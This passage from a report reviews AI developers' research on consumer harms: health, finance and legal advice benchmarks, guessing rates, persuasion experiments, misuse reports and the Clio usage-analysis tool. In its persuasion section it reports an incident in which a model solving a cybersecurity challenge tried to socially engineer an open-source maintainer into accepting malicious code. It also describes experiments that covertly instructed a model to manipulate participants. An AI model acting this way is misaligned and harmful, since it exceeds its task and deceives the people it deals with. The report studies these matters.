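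*MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models writes the benchmark. OpenAI has partly addressed this by publishing the HealthBench data and grading method. It also compared GPT-4.1's grades with doctors' grades. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other.

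OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors. It asked physicians to write replies to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher. But writing one reply to a stranger is a small part of a doctor's job, and leaves out the examination and most of the questions a doctor would ask. OpenAI also says that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but it gives no starting rate, as with its mental health figures. With billions of health messages a week, even one such reply in a thousand would mean about a million a week.

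### The study in Kenyan clinics

OpenAI also helped test a medical tool on real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The researchers came from Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi County government. Penda gave about half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

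Independent physicians then read the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. For treatment, that means one error avoided in every 14 visits. The clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings, because the share of visits in which their first draft drew a red signal fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

It is less clear whether AI Consult helped patients recover. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. The physicians also judged errors from written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record-keeping rather than the care.

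GPT-4.1's grades of the same visits showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. In OpenAI's work on users in distress, automated tests also showed a larger improvement than clinicians found.

The Penda study is the strongest evidence that a developer has studied more than the quality of answers. But it tested a tool for trained clinicians, who can recognise and ignore bad advice more easily than most people who ask ChatGPT about their health.

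### Good answers that did not help

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well ordinary people assess medical problems with help from LLMs. In the autumn of 2024, the Oxford-led team gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

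Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, a third of which were correct, and the conditions people put in their final answers were only slightly more accurate.

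Doctors learn much of what they need for a diagnosis by questioning the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Most medical tests of AI start from a tidy description of the case, so they don't measure how well a model gathers this information.

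The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict them, and neither did tests with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to that of the human participants. Much of the research on users in distress also relies on simulated users, so it may have the same weakness.

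The participants were not actually ill, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less. The models tested are also more than two years old. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for missing context more reliably than older models, which should help with one of the main problems that Bean and colleagues found. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models and real people, so nobody outside the companies knows how much this has helped.

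Repeating the experiment would cost very little, since Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or less than £3,000 in total. Even with the cost of staff and software, a company could afford to run such an experiment before every major release. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors seem to have published one, which is probably the best argument for the charge of neglect in health, where the companies otherwise have a good record.

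Newer studies without human users had mixed results. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did better than two competing models on questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough.

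### Disputed tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that physicians had given more than 600,000 pieces of feedback on model outputs across 30 areas of health, and that OpenAI assessed the replies with HealthBench. This was a serious effort, but it again examined the quality of replies.

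Outside researchers tested the product within weeks. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

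The 52% comes from 64 responses to only four cases, each involving either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a supplementary test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, so the 52% can't be applied to emergencies in general. It seems to recognise obvious emergencies but miss some whose danger depends on how the illness is likely to develop.

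The test format also mattered. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on its own asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

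That may not fully answer the criticism, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues got a different result when they used the original cases. The models appeared to miss more of the emergencies in free text (50%) than with the original format (17%). In each of these free-text errors, the model had recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as the second most urgent option. Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a particular sign appeared, which a four-point scale cannot record. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region.

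A less publicised result is harder to attribute to the format. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a crisis line banner in all 16. When they added normal blood test results, it displayed the banner in none. The format was the same both times, and blood tests have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

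In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice allegedly often came with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. Even if proven, a single case could not show how often such advice does harm. But a benchmark that tests only single replies would probably miss the kind of failure he alleges, in which a person puts off care after a series of reassuring answers.

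### Financial advice

OpenAI's main published work on consumer finance is a benchmark announced in May 2026, together with a feature that lets ChatGPT users connect their bank accounts. More than 50 finance professionals helped develop the criteria and grade the answers. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model, scored 79 out of 100, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5.

These scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark is internal. The missing 21 points could come from vague explanations or from wrong statements about tax, which would matter far more to someone about to sell their shares. Readers can look up why a model lost points on HealthBench, but OpenAI has not given them a way to do so here.

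The benchmark also combines the quality and accuracy of answers, so it does not measure whether people end up with less debt or better savings. OpenAI could study these financial outcomes more easily than health outcomes, because users who connect their accounts give it a record of their balances and spending. With their consent, it could compare people who got the feature early with people who got it later. It would have a commercial reason to be careful about what it found, because it plans to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT.

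Outside tests of consumer advice are fewer and older than tests of health advice. Grieve reported in *Money* that an early version of ChatGPT Search answered only 65% of financial questions correctly in one website's test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists benchmarks for tax, mortgages and corporate finance, but much of the work they test is closer to an accountant's or analyst's job than to advising someone who can't pay their credit card bill.

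### Legal advice

OpenAI does not appear to have published any study or benchmark of the legal advice that ChatGPT gives consumers. The closest work by a developer is Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance, which covered law as one of nine topics but measured flattery, not whether the advice was correct. Anthropic found people asking Claude about immigration, medication doses and debt, and some said they were using AI because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. Claude often tells such people to consult a lawyer, which is good advice that they may be unable to follow. Anthropic said it planned to create evaluations for these high-stakes topics, including legal ones.

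Anthropic has also let outsiders use its data. Its *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a project by a Stanford University laboratory, one of three groups that each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations without reading them. The laboratory found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. If these findings are right, the companies have done the least research on some of the most consequential uses of their products.

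Most of what is known about consumers comes from outside the companies. JUSTICE, a UK legal charity, and its academic partner describe *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* as the first large-scale study of how the public uses chatbots for legal help. They surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, and Law Gazette reports that 16% of those had used a chatbot for it. Only 6% had used a chatbot and nothing else, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. This is somewhat reassuring, because people who also talk to a lawyer or an advice charity have a chance to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

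Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* describes two doctoral students' analysis of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. The share of cases that people other than prisoners filed without a lawyer rose from an average of 11% to nearly 17%, which the students attributed partly to AI. More people may be getting access to the courts, or more may be filing hopeless cases at their own expense. Someone would have to compare how the cases ended to tell which.

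Invented citations are the best-known danger of legal advice from AI, and at least one current test penalises them heavily. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 tasks in 24 areas of law. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Points earned elsewhere therefore can't make up for a serious error, and health benchmarks could use the same rule for dangerous errors. But the tasks are ones that lawyers do, and a lawyer is much more likely than a tenant facing eviction to check that a case exists.

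### How often models guess

A person without expert knowledge depends heavily on a chatbot to indicate when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with difficult factual questions in areas that include health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered, though "guessing rate" would be a better name.

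In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In posts about new models that October and November, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out all the questions the model got right. The firm's published scores make it possible to work out roughly what two models did with every 100 questions:

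| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Claude Fable 5.1 gave nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. About one in four of Claude's definite answers were wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Gemini's. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Claude, but someone who needs to know an appeal deadline would probably be better off with Gemini. The questions are deliberately hard and test recall, so error rates should be lower for everyday questions and for chatbots that look up the answer.

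Developers have studied why models give false answers. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, proves that the first stage of training would produce some errors even if the training data had none. A model could avoid them by always replying "I don't know", but nobody would want to use it. Later training can make a model more or less likely to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage companies to train models that attempt every question. This research is useful for medical, legal and financial advice. The gap between Gemini and its competitors suggests that the companies could reduce guessing considerably if they were willing to give up some correct answers.

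### Danger or market

Companies may study health more because bad medical advice is more dangerous, or because health is a market they want to enter. The danger surely explains some of it, since bad advice about chest pain can kill someone within hours, while people can usually correct a mistake on a tax return. Health was also the largest topic in Anthropic's study, at 27% of requests for guidance, compared with 11% for personal finance.

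But some legal mistakes are also irreversible, such as missing a deadline in a deportation case, so danger alone does not explain why the research matches the products so closely. OpenAI published its finance scores in the announcement of its finance feature. Its health research supports ChatGPT Health and separate products for clinicians and hospitals. It does not seem to have a comparable product for consumers with legal problems, and it has not published a benchmark for them. This fits what one developer told Reuel and colleagues, that evaluations tend to go ahead when they help product adoption.

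HealthBench came out eight months before ChatGPT Health, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI built it for commercial reasons, because a company planning to enter the market would also want a test first. A practical explanation for the focus on health is that a legal benchmark is harder to build, because the answer to a question about eviction can differ between states, while doctors in different countries agree on how to treat a stroke. But OpenAI could start with one country or a few common problems.

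The commercial explanation for the differences between the three fields seems stronger. It doesn't make the health research less useful to patients, but it suggests that people with legal problems will have to wait until a company sees a business in helping them or someone outside the companies does the research. Anthropic's planned evaluations would be evidence against this view if they cover legal questions and Anthropic publishes the results.

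## Research on persuasion

Persuasion matters to both sides of the dispute over future and present harms. A future model working against its makers could talk people into helping it, and a present chatbot could change how its users vote or what they buy. The first danger is no longer wholly hypothetical. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident during the institute's testing in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

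Researchers test for a dangerous capability by telling a model to be as persuasive as it can and measuring how far people's opinions move. To learn how a product affects its customers, they would instead have to leave the model as it is and measure how often it sways people who were using it for something else.

Company policies mostly concern manipulation, which is narrower than persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. The two are hard to tell apart when a chatbot gives only true facts but leaves out half of them.

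### How developers' policies changed

Anthropic published the study *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* in April 2024. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cites it as an example of developers beginning to address manipulation and related ideas publicly. Anthropic's study is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since.

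OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the gravest risks. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable models, listed four categories of risk to track: persuasion, cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical".

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole.

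*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) said in its headline that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". This makes OpenAI sound less concerned than it claimed to be, because the company said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

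The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can fix once they appear, but argues that mass persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo after it starts. That is a good objection for the extreme case, but the criteria also exclude, by design, most slow harms to ordinary customers. Suppose a chatbot led each of a billion users to waste $200 a year. The $200 billion total would count as severe, but the harm would probably fail the last criterion because the company could stop it with an update.

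OpenAI also promised to keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities". As an example, it linked to its research with MIT on emotional reliance, but that project's trial did not measure whether ChatGPT changed anyone's opinions.

OpenAI has since added manipulation back to its policies in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and it sets no capability levels that would trigger safeguards. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

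This is sensible for covert propaganda, because the harm depends on who uses the model and what they do with it. But monitoring for coordinated campaigns would not reveal whether ChatGPT nudges an ordinary customer towards a bad decision.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's policy. The category covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe harm. King (2026) still described the category as exploratory in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, published in March 2026, but by then the company had tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model it had released, in experiments on people.

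### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, people believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one, and later chose whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

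About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to persuade them to take one side. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Gemini was most effective in finance, where both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and made people more likely to stake their bonus. In health, only the version told to manipulate people reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and neither version significantly affected whether people paid for the supplement.

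In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions usually changed opinions and behaviour about equally often, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change of opinion. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to measure a model's influence.

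Even in the version of the study that produced the 8.8% figure, Gemini had a secret goal, which it doesn't normally have when a customer asks about pensions. The study had no group that used Gemini without one, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as the rate at which Gemini manipulates its users. King presents the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but King's caution that the behaviour seen in the laboratory does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors" is a better guide to interpreting the result.

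The experiments are still serious work. They measured what people did as well as what they said, and they covered India, where results differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested only in its home country would have missed these differences.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The strongest evidence of what AI can do when told to persuade comes from outside the companies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI models and people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral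 topic.

The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control conversation, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

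The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they still lost.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI as slow and brief as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

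In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the fundraisers' increase of 6.6 pence. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment, so the result may not carry over to larger sums.

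Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

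On a question with two possible answers, the eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034), so calling it 21 times as persuasive would be an exaggeration.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. This fits Tadepalli's (2026) complaint in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that nobody has found real-world effects to match the laboratory results. But an effect of 1 point would be very hard to spot from outside, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that chatbots have no influence on politics.

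### What this means for products

A chatbot's influence depends on how often people discuss a decision with it, how much each conversation changes their views, and how long the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the size and duration of the change for conversations they had arranged. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that how often people have these conversations may matter most, and companies can measure that far more easily than anyone else because they have the conversation records.

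Persuasion may work quite differently in shopping than in politics. Someone who asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy has raised the subject themselves and is about to choose, so a hidden bias towards one brand would need to work only until they paid. The small political effect is therefore little reassurance about commercial persuasion, especially once a company sells advertising inside its chatbot.

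Outside researchers have begun to study commercial persuasion by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work showing that AI can persuade people to make purchases, and *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) uses commercial conversations to contrast advice that serves the buyer with the work of a sales representative. The closest studies by AI developers are probably Google DeepMind's experiments with invented funds and supplements.

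A chatbot can also influence people just by giving them information or advice. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026), Gorodnichenko and Heil studied about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending.

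That may have been good advice, but it means a company can't rule out influence by checking that its chatbot avoids threats and false urgency. It would also have to check which facts and options the chatbot presents. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics, and one-sided selection of true facts was not among them.

Warning people that a chatbot will try to persuade them might make it less persuasive, but the evidence is inconclusive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference. The two results are compatible, because the second was too imprecise to rule out a reduction of as much as 6 points.

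AI developers have published few experiments on persuasion, and those use staged settings. The UK AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants, about eight times as many as in Google DeepMind's nine studies. OpenAI examines real users' accounts, but mainly to find people who misuse its products.

The nearest thing to a study of customers is *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's analysis of disempowerment in Claude conversations. But the researchers had only transcripts, so they couldn't compare people's opinions before and after or see what they did next. No developer seems to have published a measurement of how much its chatbot changes ordinary customers' opinions or purchases so, judging by published work, the charge of neglect is fair on persuasion. A company could start by asking consenting users what they planned to buy before they consulted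 the chatbot and what they bought afterwards.

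## Misuse reports and studies of how people use chatbots

The developers' strongest evidence against the charge of neglect comes from their investigations of people who misuse their chatbots and their studies of how other people use them. Both cover products already on sale and draw on records that only the companies hold.

### Reports on banned accounts

OpenAI has published reports on malicious use since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, other fraud and several covert influence operations. Later reports in 2026 were often narrower. The most recent, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October), describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that hid behind fake journalists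 and a fake think tank.

Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model by training a new one on its answers).

Both companies describe who seems to have been behind the accounts, what they were trying to do and how the company responded, usually by banning the accounts. Anthropic says it also used what it learned to improve its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

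In some of these reports, AI appears to have played only a minor role. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October report set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by these employees rather than AI-generated text.

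Outsiders can sometimes check a case. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Fortune (2026) found that one author on the institute's website didn't know it was using her name, and that some of the listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. Fortune's findings support OpenAI's description of the website, but only OpenAI can see what the accounts asked ChatGPT to do.

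The reports are much less useful for judging how common misuse is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. That analysis covers one kind of misuse and only the people Anthropic caught.

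OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, "up to three times more often" than they use it for scams. The company presents this ratio as good news. If "millions" means at least 2 million, and the ratio is at most three to one, then people use ChatGPT for scams at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI doesn't define a "use", and one gang translating its messages could account for thousands. The true number could also be higher, because scammers, unlike people checking a suspicious message, have reason to hide what the text is for.

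The companies can't know how much misuse they miss. OpenAI reported in 2025 that offenders increasingly seem to use several companies' models, which gives each company only part of the evidence. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with any of these companies.

### How Clio analyses conversations

Anthropic built Clio, the tool behind its count of emotional conversations, to find patterns across millions of chats without anyone reading them. It is also useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

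1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Tamkin and colleagues call the answers "facets". The model has instructions to leave out private details, so a tenant's long complaint about mould might become "write to a landlord about a repair".
2. Software converts one facet, such as the topic, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm then groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
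3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

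To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. The analysis cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so computing costs are a poor reason not to look for harm.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. The traffic it covers varies by study. When Anthropic let three outside groups use it in 2026, the samples came from the Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded business customers and developers who use Claude through its API. Anthropic's own economic studies also include some of that developer traffic.

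For safety investigations, Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections. It keeps small groups in the results, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

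Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's automated filters. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and questions about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. Few companies publish anything about what their filters miss. In this study, another Claude model classified conversations as concerning or not, so its errors affect the comparison.

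### Privacy and the search for harm

Outsiders disagree about how private Clio is. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published groups. They couldn't, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) got a different result by assuming a more capable attacker, who can plant conversations in the data before Clio analyses it. The researchers tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because the company reveals the sampling dates only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues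 reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance.

The attack matters for research on harm because stronger privacy protection hides rare events, though it doesn't cast doubt on Clio's findings about how people use Claude. If a harm appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000, the size each outside group received, would contain about 25 cases. With a minimum group size of 50 conversations, the example Annamalai and colleagues give, Clio would discard all 25. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. Researchers can partly get around this by taking a larger sample or first filtering for the conversations they want, but they have to know what they're looking for, and Clio's main attraction is that it can find things nobody expected.

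Clio also cannot show what happened after a conversation, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. A study of dependence needs to follow the same people over time, which the pilot's privacy rules did not allow. Anthropic says it would have to revisit those rules if it supported such research. It can already trace accounts when it suspects abuse, but it has published no comparable effort to learn whether its heaviest users are doing worse. The difference is partly justified, because catching a criminal is a better reason to examine someone's account than general curiosity about their welfare, but users' consent would remove most of the objection to examining their accounts for welfare research.

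Errors can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. It also warns that Claude's summaries sometimes "assume the worst". A critic with access to Clio could produce an alarming but worthless statistic by wording a question badly.

### The large usage studies

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the largest published study of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's economic research team wrote it with the Harvard economist David Deming. They used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations and followed ChatGPT's growth from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. They found that messages unrelated to work, once 53% of the total, were growing faster than messages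 about work.

That finding should interest anyone worried about harm to users, because it means most conversations with ChatGPT take place outside work, where no colleague or employer would notice a problem. OpenAI drew a different lesson, saying in its summary that ChatGPT creates economic value in both personal and professional use, and that access to AI should be "treated as a basic right".

Anthropic's counterpart is the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. As of mid-November, the latest edition was from June 2026. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, but Anthropic now samples conversations continuously and has Claude classify what each one produces. The table shows the share of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products that produced each of the two most common outputs.

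| Purpose of conversation | Explanations | Documents and reports |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 15% |
| Work | 9% | 20% |
| Coursework | 20% | 21% |
| Personal | 25% | 6% |

Guidance came third, at 11% of all conversations, and more than 80% of it was personal.

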